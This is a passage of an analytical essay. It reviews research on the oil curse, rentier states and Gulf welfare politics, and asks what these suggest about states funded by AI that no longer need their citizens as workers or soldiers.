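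In *Refining the Oil Curse* (2014), Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave studied the 1973 oil price shock with synthetic control. This method compares a country with a weighted blend of similar countries that did not undergo the change. If a blend of 60 per cent of one country and 40 per cent of another had closely followed an oil exporter's path up to 1973, the blend's later path would serve as an estimate of where the exporter would have gone without the windfall. Liou and Musgrave found no single effect common to the countries they examined, which makes it hard to believe that oil money pushes every government in the same direction. However, the estimate is reliable only if the blend closely matches the exporter, and it is difficult to find countries without oil that resembled a Gulf monarchy before 1973.

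Sarah Brooks and Marcus Kurtz argue in *Oil and Democracy* (2016) that how much oil a country produces depends partly on how developed it already is, and not just on geology, because extracting oil takes capital, engineers and an industrial base. After accounting for this and for the tendency of countries to become democratic when their neighbours do, they found that oil was not necessarily a curse for democracy and might even be a blessing.

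The problem they describe could bias the results in either direction. Rich democracies invest more in extraction, which could hide a harmful effect of oil by making producers look more democratic than oil alone would make them. Andersen and Ross suspect that this explains why oil and democracy seemed to go together before the 1970s. But a ruined economy makes a dictatorship look more reliant on oil, which exaggerates the harm. Without knowing which bias is larger, one can't say whether a simple comparison of countries overstates or understates the curse.

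### Protection from citizens or from rivals

In 1969, eight years after Libya began exporting oil, army officers led by Muammar Gaddafi overthrew its king. Libya was an autocracy before and after the coup, so a study of democratic transitions would record no change, even though one regime had replaced another.

In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes distinguished between dictatorships that give way to democracy and those that lose power to rival autocrats. After accounting for lasting differences between countries, they found that more oil wealth helped dictatorships survive mainly by lowering the risk that rival autocrats would remove them. They also found that oil income raised military spending in dictatorships, and suggested that well-funded officers have less reason to stage a coup.

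This does not necessarily contradict Andersen and Ross, because the two studies measure different things. Andersen and Ross's table simply compares transition rates between countries, without fixed effects. Their regressions include fixed effects but track democracy scores, which can fall or fail to rise without a change of regime. Oil may have protected dictators from their colleagues throughout the period and also begun to hold back democracy after 1980.

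The difference matters for rentier state theory because Luciani and Beblawi explained why ordinary people stay quiet. A ruler who uses oil money to keep his generals loyal may survive just as long, but his survival then has little to do with whether he taxes shopkeepers. The finding supports the view that oil helps autocrats stay in power, but only weakly supports the claim that they do so by freeing their citizens from tax.

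### What the studies add up to

A meta-analysis can help make sense of these conflicting results by combining estimates from many studies and looking for reasons why they differ. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that countries with more oil were less democratic, by more than a trivial amount, but that the relationship varied with the setting. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, for instance, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

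Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. If comparisons between countries exaggerate the harm that oil does, an average of those comparisons will exaggerate it too.

Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* summarises a later literature review by Ross. His main claim in the review is that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is narrower than his 2001 claim that oil makes countries less democratic in general. He also links oil to certain kinds of corruption and, under some conditions, to civil war in countries that aren't rich.

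More recent sceptics accept that the oil states of the Middle East and North Africa are unusually undemocratic but doubt that oil made them so. They argue that events particular to that region explain most of what looked like a worldwide pattern. Britain, for example, protected the ruling families of Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar before oil made them rich. Without that protection, they might have lost power, or larger neighbours might have absorbed their territory. Ross's own test partly supports this argument, since most of the effect he estimated for oil disappeared when he treated the Arabian Peninsula separately. But the argument doesn't explain why the gap in democracy between countries with and without oil opened up only around 1980, decades after British protection began.

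### Oil and growth

Research on whether resources slow economic growth has followed a similar course. In *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995), Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries with high resource exports relative to GDP around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades, even after adjusting for how rich they were at the start. Their measure has the same flaw as Ross's, because a country whose other industries are failing will appear rich in resources. According to NYU DRI, Brunnschweiler and Bulte distinguished having resources from relying on them, and found that countries with more resources tended to grow faster and have better institutions.

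*Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (2016), by Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and Ayaz Zeynalov, combines 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 per cent of the papers in this literature report that resources slow growth, 40 per cent find no effect and 20 per cent find that resources speed it up. After correcting for differences in method and for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour striking results, the paper finds weak overall support for the idea that resources slow growth. Much of the disagreement came from whether a study measured a country's reliance on resources or the amount it had, and whether it let the effect depend on the quality of the country's institutions.

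A country can also grow slowly and still be richer than it would have been without oil. Suppose oil doubles a country's income per head overnight, from 10,000 dollars to 20,000, and its economy then grows by 1 per cent a year, while a similar country without oil grows by 2 per cent. The country without oil would need about 70 years to catch up. In a study of growth rates, the oil country would look cursed for all of that time, even though its people would be richer.

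### How well each claim holds up

The claim that oil prolongs autocracy is the best supported of the four. Researchers tend to find that dictators with oil last longer, even when they disagree about why and about whether citizens or generals are the main threat to them. The main doubt, raised by Brooks and Kurtz among others, is whether anyone has yet separated the effect of oil from the effects of other traits of the countries that produce it.

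The evidence that oil hinders democratisation is weaker, and it depends on the period. Since about 1980, oil has probably made a transition to democracy less likely, by an amount that varies a lot between countries, but it has not always prevented one. Mexico, Nigeria and Indonesia, all major oil producers, moved from authoritarian government to competitive elections around the turn of the century.

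There is little evidence that oil destroys existing democracies. Of the claims about oil and democracy, this one matters most for the United States and other democracies, but it has the least support from oil states. Andersen and Ross mention several studies which find that oil keeps autocracies from changing but has no effect, on average, on democracies. Venezuela, the most obvious possible exception, was already a major oil exporter when its democracy began in 1958, and that democracy survived the boom of the 1970s and the slump of the 1980s before it broke down under Hugo Chávez and his successor.

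Oil probably doesn't make people poorer in general. Some countries have wasted enormous sums of oil money, and oil may have made civil wars more likely in some poor countries. But it is unclear whether oil's average effect on growth is positive or negative, and people in the Gulf states are far richer than they would have been without it. The average record of oil states therefore doesn't support Drago and Laine's prediction that governments funded by AI would leave most of their people in poverty.

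## Why some oil rulers share the money and others keep it

Oil's average effects are a poor guide to what any particular ruler will do with the money. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over 8,000 dollars a year per person from natural resources. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each spent decades under one man, Sultan Qaboos in Oman from 1970 and President Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea from 1979. By 2010 Oman had cut child mortality to 9 deaths per thousand live births. Equatorial Guinea's fell only from 263 in 1971 to 109 in 2010, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Apart from the security services, Obiang's government barely functioned, and his small entourage controlled the oil money.

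Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, use this contrast to ask why some oil rulers are generous. The figures exaggerate the contrast a little. Oman has exported oil since 1967, but Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the mid-1990s, so Obiang had had far fewer years of oil money by 2010. Even so, Oman went from 3 schools to 68 in the three years after Qaboos took power, which suggests that Obiang could have done a good deal in fifteen years.

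### Models that expect theft

Scholars who build formal models of oil politics have mostly tried to explain rulers like Obiang. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explain how a ruler can rob nearly everyone and survive. Suppose he falls only if two regions rise against him together, and his fall would be worth $60 million to each. If the north starts a revolt, he can offer the south $70 million to stay loyal, and oil makes that offer believable. People in the north foresee this, so they never revolt, and the ruler never has to pay.

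Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2009) that some public goods are dangerous to a ruler. A free press, for example, helps people organise against him. A ruler who lives on taxes may have to tolerate such goods, because people produce less without them, but one who lives on oil can respond to a growing revolt by taking them away.

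On this view, an oil ruler neglects his people partly because they bring him little revenue and partly because educated citizens may be better at overthrowing him.

### Oman before and after 1970

Sultan Said bin Taimur, Qaboos's father, behaved much as the models predict. He was terrified of debt, and he stalled most of the few schools and clinics he had started. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968, when oil income was already growing, he allocated 75 per cent of his budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. Oman under Said did have the abject poverty that Irwin and colleagues attribute to the present-day country.

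Left-wing rebels in Oman's southern region of Dhofar took up arms in 1965. Three years later they declared themselves Marxists and set out to take over all of Oman and the sheikhdoms next to it. Their main complaint was that Omanis stayed poor while oil income rose and people in neighbouring states lived better every year. In 1969 a second group began to organise young people in the rest of Oman. When it attacked the army there in 1970, Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British help.

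Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days of taking power. By 1971 he had more than doubled total spending, from 20.6 million rials to 46 million, which was still only 92 per cent of revenue. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 in six months. He also kept spending on the army, and in 1975 defence and security took 45 per cent of a budget of more than 500 million rials. British diplomats reported that the new services were winning rebels over and splitting their movement. He had defeated the rebellion by 1976.

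Oman's history shows that oil money alone doesn't make a ruler generous, since Said had oil money and shared very little. It less clearly shows that threatened rulers choose to share. Said faced an armed revolt for five years and still refused, and policy changed only when his son and his foreign backers removed him. If someone is able to remove them, stingy rulers may fall more often, which would produce the same pattern without any of them changing their minds. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that the family rivalry and the British role make Oman unusual.

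### Which threats make rulers share

Eibl and Hertog accept the models' starting point, that rulers want to stay in power and otherwise take as much as they can. They argue that an oil ruler will build a welfare state when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. A week-long riot is too brief to change policy for long. A ruler can buy off threatening generals or cousins individually, which costs less than building hospitals. Separatists want their own state, so better schools across the country won't satisfy them, and rulers usually fight them or punish their region by withdrawing services. Welfare also could not have prevented the best-known threat to Obiang, a plot by foreign mercenaries in 2004.

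Oil lets a ruler pay for soldiers and schools at the same time. A threatened ruler without oil often has to choose between them, or tax the rich and make new enemies. Eibl and Hertog think oil rulers prefer welfare to elections because welfare takes little of their income and leaves them in control of policy.

The other Gulf monarchies had similar scares. Qataris carried pictures of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser through the streets in 1963, and public services expanded rapidly over the rest of the decade. The Saudi monarchy survived at least two attempted coups by nationalist officers, and rival princes competed for support by promising welfare. Kuwait's timing fits this pattern less well. Beblawi dates the decision to share oil money there to the early 1950s, years after the unrest of 1938 but before the large nationalist protests of the late 1950s. Every Gulf monarchy faced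 such a movement sooner or later, so none can show what a ruler would have done without one.

### Tests across countries

Eibl and Hertog therefore studied countries worldwide. They counted a government as threatened once experts rated the threat from movements outside normal politics at 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, and a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per person a year from oil. They used a form of synthetic control to estimate how health and schooling would have developed without the threat. The table gives the estimates in *From Rents to Welfare*, fifteen years after the threat began, for movements that wanted to take over the central government.

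| Outcome | Oil-rich countries | Threatened oil-rich countries in the test | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to health care (0 to 4) | +0.25 | 14 | −0.01 |
| Equal access to education (0 to 4) | +0.22 | 16 | −0.09 |
| Primary school enrolment | +9.7 points | 7 | −5.9 points |
| Secondary school enrolment | +15.0 points | 9 | −0.5 points |

This looks like strong support, and separatist movements had no consistent effect, as the argument predicts, but the software behind these estimates contained an error. Green and Aronow (2026) describe it in *Undocumented Behavior in the gsynth R package and its Consequences*. The program estimated a model's accuracy only from its fit to the data used to build it, when it should also have used the model's errors on cases left out. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit old data almost perfectly and still predict badly. When Green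 and Aronow tested the program on made-up policies that had no effect in American states, its 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero only 49 per cent of the time.

When Green and Aronow put the missing step back, the margins of error in Eibl and Hertog's main results became about 3.5 to 5 times as large. Only the estimate for secondary schools remained statistically significant, and only barely. The true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 30 points. Green and Aronow also tried the standard version of the method, which is the one described in Eibl and Hertog's text, and none of the four estimates was significant. The software's author has acknowledged the error, though he doubts that restoring the step is enough to make the procedure valid. With so few threatened countries, the method probably can't distinguish a large effect from none.

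Eibl and Hertog also ran a simpler test, which Green and Aronow didn't repeat. It compares changes in threatened countries with changes in others and lets the effect of a threat vary with oil income. For access to health care, the estimated effect is −0.422 + 0.135 × the natural log of oil income per person. That is a gain of 0.79 on the four-point scale at 8,000 dollars per person, and a loss of 0.11 at 10 dollars. For secondary schools, the estimated gain at 8,000 dollars is about 8 percentage points, roughly half the estimate in the table. For primary schools there was no clear pattern. The gains also seem to occur when the threat comes from left-wing movements rather than religious or fascist ones, perhaps because the left asks for redistribution, although there were too few of the others to be sure.

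So the argument now rests mainly on the Gulf histories and this simpler test. It is still plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2023.

The prediction that unthreatened oil rulers will steal has even less support in this research. Drago and Laine took it from Eibl and Hertog as their default, but Eibl and Hertog say they did not test it. Most other studies do find that resource income goes with worse health and schooling, but many of them compare countries with the same income per head, which is unfair to oil states. If oil raises a poor country's income from 2,000 dollars a head to 10,000, these studies compare it with countries that reached 10,000 by building up industry over several generations. The oil country's schools may look bad in that comparison even if they are much better than they would have been without oil. The few studies that avoid this problem find that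 resources improve health and education on average.

### When oil reassures the rich

Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) concerns landowners and industrialists who fear that a poor majority would vote to tax them. Suppose voters want public services that cost 20 billion dollars, and rich families would pay half the taxes. Democracy would cost those families 10 billion. If oil revenue covered 16 billion, they would pay only 2 billion and have much less reason to support a coup.

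Dunning recognises that oil also gives people more reason to seize power. He expects the reassuring effect to be stronger where private wealth is very unequal, because the rich there have the most to fear from taxation, and where oil doesn't dominate the economy. This could help explain why Venezuela stayed democratic for so long after 1958.

His argument works because the oil money doesn't belong to the rich, but AI profits might. If the richest people in a country owned its AI companies, a tax on AI profits would be what they feared, and growth in those profits would give them more to lose from democracy. AI revenue could reassure them only if it came from somewhere else, such as foreign companies or systems the government already owned.

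### A ruler's calculation

Both Qaboos and Obiang can look rational in a simple example. A ruler receives 8 billion dollars a year and keeps whatever he doesn't spend, provided nobody overthrows him that year. Welfare costs 2 billion and cuts the yearly risk of overthrow from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. If he shares, he has a 95 per cent chance of keeping 6 billion, worth 5.7 billion on average. If he keeps everything, he has a 70 per cent chance of keeping 8 billion, worth 5.6 billion on average, so sharing is slightly better for him.

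The other rows of the table change the risk and the cost. The last two columns give his expected income in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Risk without welfare | Risk with welfare | Cost of welfare | If he keeps | If he shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat of revolt | 30% | 5% | 2 billion | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| AI surveillance | 10% | 5% | 2 billion | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| AI surveillance, cheap welfare | 10% | 5% | 0.2 billion | 7.2 | 7.41 |
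| Almost no threat, cheap welfare | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2 billion | 7.92 | 7.76 |

In general, sharing pays when

c / Y < (p − q) / (1 − q)

where Y is his income, c is the cost of welfare, p is the risk without welfare and q is the risk with it. By this rule he would pay up to about 2.1 billion dollars in the first row, 420 million in the second and third, and 40 million in the last. AI lowers both the price of welfare and the amount he is willing to pay for it, so the outcome depends on which falls faster.

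The ruler in the table thinks only about this year, but real rulers usually hope to last longer. Suppose he expects to live another twenty years and collects the money in every year he stays in power. He can then expect more from sharing than from keeping in all four rows. The totals are about 73 billion dollars against 63 billion in the second row, and 148 billion against 144 billion in the last. If he is overthrown, he loses the income from all the later years, so even a small reduction in risk is worth paying for. If welfare costs 0.2 billion and halves the risk, keeping the money leaves him better off over twenty years only when the yearly risk is below about half a per cent.

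The example leaves out threats that welfare can't reduce. If most of a ruler's danger comes from his generals, free clinics won't change it much, and he would do better to spend the 2 billion on the generals. More welfare may not steadily reduce the danger either. Cordella and Onder (2020) concluded in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. They also found that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. A ruler who wants to spend as little as possible might therefore be safer giving nothing.

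### Drago and Laine's three objections

One of Drago and Laine's objections to relying on threats of revolt is that the ruler would still have an incentive to neglect people. This is true of the ruler in the example, who shares only out of self-interest. But a politician who builds hospitals only to win votes has the same incentive, and the hospitals still treat patients. The objection explains why people's benefits would be insecure, but whether they would lose them depends on whether the threat of revolt lasts.

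Their second objection is that a regime that gave in once could return to repression. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on how capitalism survives, calls this a commitment problem. A ruler's promises during a passing threat aren't credible once the threat is over, unless he turns them into something hard to reverse, such as voting rights or constitutional rights to welfare.

Oman is a partial answer. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services for decades, without giving Omanis any right to demand them. One likely reason is that withdrawing benefits can provoke protests. If closing the clinics would raise the risk of overthrow from 5 per cent back to 30, the first row of the table still describes the ruler's choice, even when there are no rebels. This protection lasts only as long as angry people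 can threaten him, so it doesn't answer the remaining objection.

The table partly supports the objection about AI surveillance and autonomous drones. A short-sighted ruler shares the money in the first row but not in the second, although he is equally greedy in both. A ruler who looks twenty years ahead would stop sharing only if revolt became almost impossible.

Better policing hasn't had this effect in the past. Eibl and Hertog found that repression rose after these threats in every type of country they studied, and that oil-rich rulers tended to use it alongside welfare. One reason is that soldiers and police can change sides, which makes repression risky. Automated force might remove that risk, though surveillance alone doesn't.

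### Whether abundance makes sharing cheap

If AI made welfare very cheap, even slight goodwill might be enough to make a ruler share. In the last row of the table, he gains only 0.16 billion dollars, or 2 per cent of what he receives, by keeping the money rather than sharing it. He would share if he cared about his people, or disliked being hated, enough to give that up. If his income rose from 8 billion dollars to 80 billion while welfare still cost 0.2 billion, sharing would be worth 79.4 billion to him and keeping the money 79.2 billion. He would then share out of self-interest alone, because he would have more to lose.

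Generosity might not have to come from the ruler. If a decent life cost almost nothing to provide, a few rich people who cared a little could pay for everyone. Some people give up meat for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them in return. But a low cost wouldn't guarantee that the rich would pay. Most farmed animals still live badly, even though better conditions would raise food prices only modestly.

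People may judge what they receive by what the ruler keeps, which is a better reason to doubt the argument than human selfishness. The Dhofar rebels were angry about poverty amid growing wealth, and a payment that looked generous in 1965 might look insulting in a country a hundred times richer. If so, the cost of keeping people content would rise with output, and part of the saving in the third row would disappear.

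A ruler may also withhold services because he fears their political effects. Said could have afforded more schools, but he thought educated people would overthrow him. If education raised a selfish ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown from 1 per cent to 3, he would refuse to provide it even if it were free, since his expected income would fall from 7.92 billion dollars to 7.76 billion. He would have no such objection to free food or entertainment. Abundance therefore makes rulers much more likely to provide comforts that don't help people organise, but does less to make them provide schools, open communication and a free press. A government that needed skilled workers would have to accept some of the risk of educating them, but one with labour-replacing AI wouldn't.

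### Benefits without political voice

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced sickness insurance and old-age pensions in the 1880s while banning the socialist party's organisations. He wanted to win over the workers without giving their leaders any power. The Gulf monarchs did something similar. In 1962 the Saudi crown prince, Faisal, promised better education and health care as well as political reform, but he kept only the promises about welfare. Bahrain's ruler responded to unrest in the mid-1950s by creating partly elected councils for education and health, and by 1964 those two services took more than half of government spending.

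Among the oil monarchies, only Kuwait's ruling family gave citizens a real share in politics along with welfare. Iraq was threatening to absorb the country, and the family probably did this because it needed to look legitimate to foreign governments that might defend it. Domestic pressure is a less likely explanation, since the other monarchies faced it too.

The way Gulf governments handed out the money also affected what citizens could claim. Beblawi describes free or nearly free services, adequate and sometimes excellent in quality, that people nevertheless received as the ruler's favour. From the early 1950s, Kuwait's government also favoured leading families directly by buying their land at prices that had little to do with its market value, to give them a stake in the new state.

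Material benefits matter a great deal. An Omani child born in 2010, for example, was far more likely to survive than one born in Equatorial Guinea. A say in government matters too, because it affects whether people can keep those benefits when the ruler or his interests change. Omanis had good public services for most of Qaboos's fifty years in power but no say in who would replace him. When he died in January 2020, the ruling family opened a sealed letter naming his cousin Haitham as the next sultan.

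## When rulers do not need citizens as workers or soldiers

Oil money freed Sultan Qaboos from relying on Omani taxpayers, but he still needed people to teach in his new schools and fight the rebels in Dhofar. Many of them were foreigners. Egyptians taught in the schools, and his army had British officers, Baluchi soldiers from Pakistan and help from Iranian troops. A ruler with oil can hire foreigners instead of relying on his own citizens, but he still depends on the people he hires.

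Labour-replacing AI might end that dependence, and this is where the comparison with oil is weakest. Oil replaces citizens' taxes, but AI could also replace clerks, police officers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state's need for its people may do more than elections to keep it responsive. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after autocrats began investing in education. But a state can need its people and still give them almost no say in government, as the Soviet Union did for seventy years while it educated its workers and conscripted its young men.

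### Foreign labour in the Gulf

No country has replaced its workforce with machines, but the smaller Gulf monarchies rely on foreigners for most private-sector work. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), so about two thirds of its residents are foreign. The political scientist Michael Herb estimates in *The Political Realities of Economic Reform in the Gulf Monarchies* (2017) that foreigners outnumber citizens by about eight to one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). That makes them about 89 per cent of the population, and the share in Qatar is similar. Foreigners make up even more of the workforce, roughly four fifths in Kuwait and more than nine tenths in Qatar and the UAE, because most migrants come to work and leave before they grow old. Economic Research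 Forum's *Qatarisation* (2025) argues that Qatar has too few citizens to raise their share of the workforce much.

About four in five employed Kuwaitis and Qataris have public jobs. The share is also high among Emiratis, although quotas have recently pushed more of them into private firms. In *The Gulf's shift away from oil is slow*, Herb told Al-Anjeri (2026) that Gulf citizens still work mainly for the state, and that the state tops up the pay of many who don't. In his view, Gulf governments hire citizens as a way of distributing oil revenue, and the citizens' pay has little to do with what they produce.

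Foreign workers have no such claim on the oil money. According to Migration Information Source, an online journal, a foreigner's right to live and work in a Gulf state depends on a sponsor, usually a citizen or a citizen-owned company. Governments also made citizenship harder to obtain, to protect the value of its privileges. For citizens, this workforce is a little like AI, because it does the work and has no vote. Unlike AI, though, migrants must be paid enough to draw them from countries such as India or Egypt, and they can go home.

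Drago and Laine give two reasons for investing in people, raising revenue and staying in power, and the second seems to matter much more in the Gulf. Herb observes that when oil prices fall, rulers make cuts where the political danger is smallest. Saudi Arabia stopped paying building contractors, who then stopped paying their foreign workers. Several governments charged foreigners more than citizens for electricity. Foreign workers, who did most of the work, bore most of the cuts, while citizens largely kept their public salaries. Employers need foreign workers as a group but can easily replace any one of them, so being useful gives each worker little bargaining power.

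### Herb's comparison of Kuwait and the UAE

In most countries, voters lose something when private business does badly, because they work for private firms or use services partly funded by those firms' taxes. A Kuwaiti government clerk loses very little. Herb (2009), in *A Nation of Bureaucrats*, used this difference to explain why Kuwait and the UAE developed differently.

Suppose a new business district would add 1 billion dollars a year to the economy. Daoud reports in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that taxes in the Gulf come to less than 5 per cent of output. At that rate the government would collect less than 50 million dollars from the district, and most of the rest would go to the owners and their foreign staff. Citizens would have to put up with the extra traffic and crowding, and they would do better to press for higher public salaries than for the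 district.

Kuwaitis could act on that interest because they had by far the strongest parliament in the Gulf. It defended state employees, and many people saw it as an obstacle to private-sector growth. Emiratis had little political voice, so policy in the UAE followed the interests of business owners, above all the ruling families, who wanted a diversified economy. Herb's later book *The Wages of Oil* (2015) treats the two countries as alternative futures for the smaller Gulf states.

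Kuwait and the UAE differ in more than their parliaments. Dubai, the centre of the UAE's diversified economy, has little oil of its own, so its ruler had a reason to attract business whatever the citizens wanted. If Herb is right, private business in Kuwait should grow faster now that the emir has suspended parliament, but it is too early to tell.

Citizens in both countries received generous benefits. Their political voice seems to have had more effect on how the economy developed than on whether the government supported them. People who lived on fixed payments funded by AI might behave like Kuwaiti clerks, defending their payments and caring little whether AI firms prospered. They would have more reason to want growth if the payments rose and fell with AI profits.

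Herb (2017) describes a "Dubai strategy" in which foreigners run a diversified economy and the government taxes it to pay for citizens' public jobs. With AI in place of the foreigners, this resembles proposals to pay everyone an income from taxes on AI. However, Herb notes that Emiratis still lived mainly on oil income, so the UAE has not yet shown that the strategy can support its citizens by itself. He thinks the strategy's long-term weakness is political, because it makes citizens a small privileged minority living on taxes that millions of other residents generate. If AI replaced those residents, the owners of the AI might still resent the arrangement.

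Other Gulf governments reserve certain jobs for citizens, and a country could similarly reserve jobs for humans. Herb argues that reserving jobs for citizens works only if officials can stop well-connected firms from hiring cheaper foreigners. Hertog (2020) adds that the generous terms citizens enjoy raise costs for private employers. Despite the quotas, foreigners' share of Gulf populations has returned to its pre-Covid level. AI might be cheaper than any migrant, which would give firms even more reason to evade a rule protecting human jobs.

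### Why the Gulf may be a special case

Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait suggest that citizens can be economically unnecessary and still receive a good income for decades. But these countries have advantages that a state funded by AI might lack.

A government can give each citizen more oil money when it has few citizens. If it shares 90 billion dollars a year among 400,000 people, roughly the number of Qatari citizens, each gets 225,000 dollars. Among Iraq's 46 million people, the same sum comes to less than 2,000 dollars each. Daoud reports that the Iraqi state employs about 40 per cent of the workforce at twice the private-sector wage. Iraq therefore also uses public jobs to share out oil money, but it can't make everyone comfortable. A trillion dollars a year from taxes on AI would give each American about 2,900 dollars.

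Family, marriage and tribe also connect Gulf rulers to many of their citizens. Qatar's ruling family alone has thousands of members. A ruler who neglected his citizens would be neglecting relatives, some of whom command soldiers or run ministries. The owners of a large AI company would have no such ties to most of the people who live on the taxes it pays.

Gulf rulers also want loyal citizens for reasons largely unrelated to economic output. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, exiled Kuwaitis, including opponents of the ruling family, met in Saudi Arabia and backed the family's return. In exchange, the family promised to restore parliament, and Kuwait held elections in 1992. Qatar and the UAE introduced military service for male citizens in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back in 2017. All three could afford to hire soldiers, and the American forces already on their territory made large citizen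 armies less necessary for defence. The rulers may have used conscription as much to build loyalty as to prepare for fighting.

When revenue falls, Gulf governments can shift much of the loss from citizens to foreigners by leaving contractors unpaid or letting visas expire. A country that had replaced its workers with AI would have few foreign workers to bear the loss, so it would have to cut payments to its own citizens or borrow.

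Citizenship itself may not protect people for ever. Kuwait revoked the citizenship of more than 71,000 people between March 2024 and April 2026, according to *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (Basir, 2026). The total is equal to nearly 5 per cent of the number of citizens and excludes wives and descendants who lost their citizenship as a result. The government has targeted women who became Kuwaiti by marriage, people with a second nationality and people it accuses of fraud. Human Rights Watch says at least three cases appeared politically motivated. In August 2026 the cabinet also approved changes that would take away naturalised citizens' political rights, as The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports.

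When a rentier state excludes some citizens, those who remain can gain financially. If 1.5 million citizens shared 60 billion dollars of oil income equally, each would get 40,000 dollars. With 71,000 fewer citizens, each would get about 42,000. A country that depended on its citizens' work would lose income along with the people, so those who remained would gain little or nothing. There is no good evidence that Kuwait's government acted to save money, but excluding citizens from a state funded by AI would also leave more income for each of the rest.

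### Automated police and soldiers

If citizens are no longer useful as workers, their remaining power comes mostly from elections and from their ability to make the country ungovernable. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI could weaken this ability. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots threatened their safety and strikes stopped their factories. Automation would make strikes harmless, and surveillance could make people afraid to protest.

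Carvalho, an economist at the University of Oxford, cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues on facial recognition in China. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress later unrest. Human police still acted on what the cameras recorded, so the study shows that AI can make police more effective but offers less evidence on whether a government could do without them.

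Bahrain gives a rough idea of how a ruler might use forces with few ties to the public. Its ruling family has long recruited police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries. When huge crowds demanded political reform in 2011, these forces helped to crush the protests, with support from Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The protesters failed to win an elected government, but Bahrain went on funding schools and hospitals.

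Machines could be more obedient than foreign recruits, who can desert or demand more pay. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials wouldn't build up rival centres of power if someone managed to control them. That would be hard. Suppose a ruler replaces 100,000 soldiers with drones maintained by 500 engineers. He no longer needs the soldiers' loyalty, but a handful of the engineers could turn the whole force against him. Automation could protect him from his citizens while making him more vulnerable to his own staff.

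The ruler might also depend on whoever supplied the AI. Carvalho warns that leading AI companies could cut off a country's access and cause the equivalent of a national strike. The power to withhold labour would then pass to a company or a foreign government, and citizens would have little claim on either.

### Faster ways to lose control

One critic of Drago and Laine's essays objects that they overemphasize economic pressure, which acts slowly. The critic expects that if people lose control for a reason other than AI systems pursuing their own goals, the cause will be a coup carried out with AI, or AI-driven propaganda or lobbying. These could take effect sooner and might call for different remedies.

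Laine replies that coups and lobbying become much easier as people's economic role shrinks, so protecting that role also defends against both. He accepts that competition often takes a long time to change how institutions behave, but says that calendar time may be the wrong measure. Presumably he means that rapid AI progress could fit decades of competition into a few years. He treats propaganda, which the essays mention only in passing, as a separate and serious threat.

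Citizens have leverage over rulers who depend on their work. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. Officials refused to carry out his orders, workers began a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines had been running the ministries, railways and power stations, Kapp might have lasted much longer.

This supports Laine only if automation comes before the coup. A general who controlled an army of drones while people still ran the power stations would face the same problem as Kapp. Lobbying can happen before automation, since a rich company can fund election campaigns while every voter still has a job. The critic is probably right that these threats could arrive first, and a country could guard against them with rules on military command and campaign money whether or not the intelligence curse is real. But Laine's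 argument helps explain why a loss of control might last. Workers can resist a government long after it seizes power, and people whose work nobody needs would have fewer ways to do so.

### The colonial comparison

Carvalho describes an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI concentrates the economy in a few hands and destroys democratic institutions, and human productivity collapses. He thinks the closest parallel would be the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, a much darker precedent than the rentier state.

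Feudal lords exploited peasants but needed them to grow food and run the estates, and this need tied the lords into relationships and obligations. Carvalho imagines rich families whose robots produce everything they want. A family might convert its car factory to make robots that cook, clean and farm the family's land. It would no longer need to hire anyone or sell anything, and the government would have few transactions to tax.

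The other part concerns what happens to people who stop working. Colonial governments took land and children from indigenous peoples and attacked their rituals, political institutions and ways of living, such as hunting and fishing. Many communities could no longer live as they had and struggled to enter the new economy. Carvalho fears that AI could start a similar spiral. If an AI system goes from beating half of programmers to beating 85 per cent, a student has less reason to learn programming. The next generation then has fewer skills, so firms automate more of the work. Children grow up with fewer working adults to learn from, which discourages them further.

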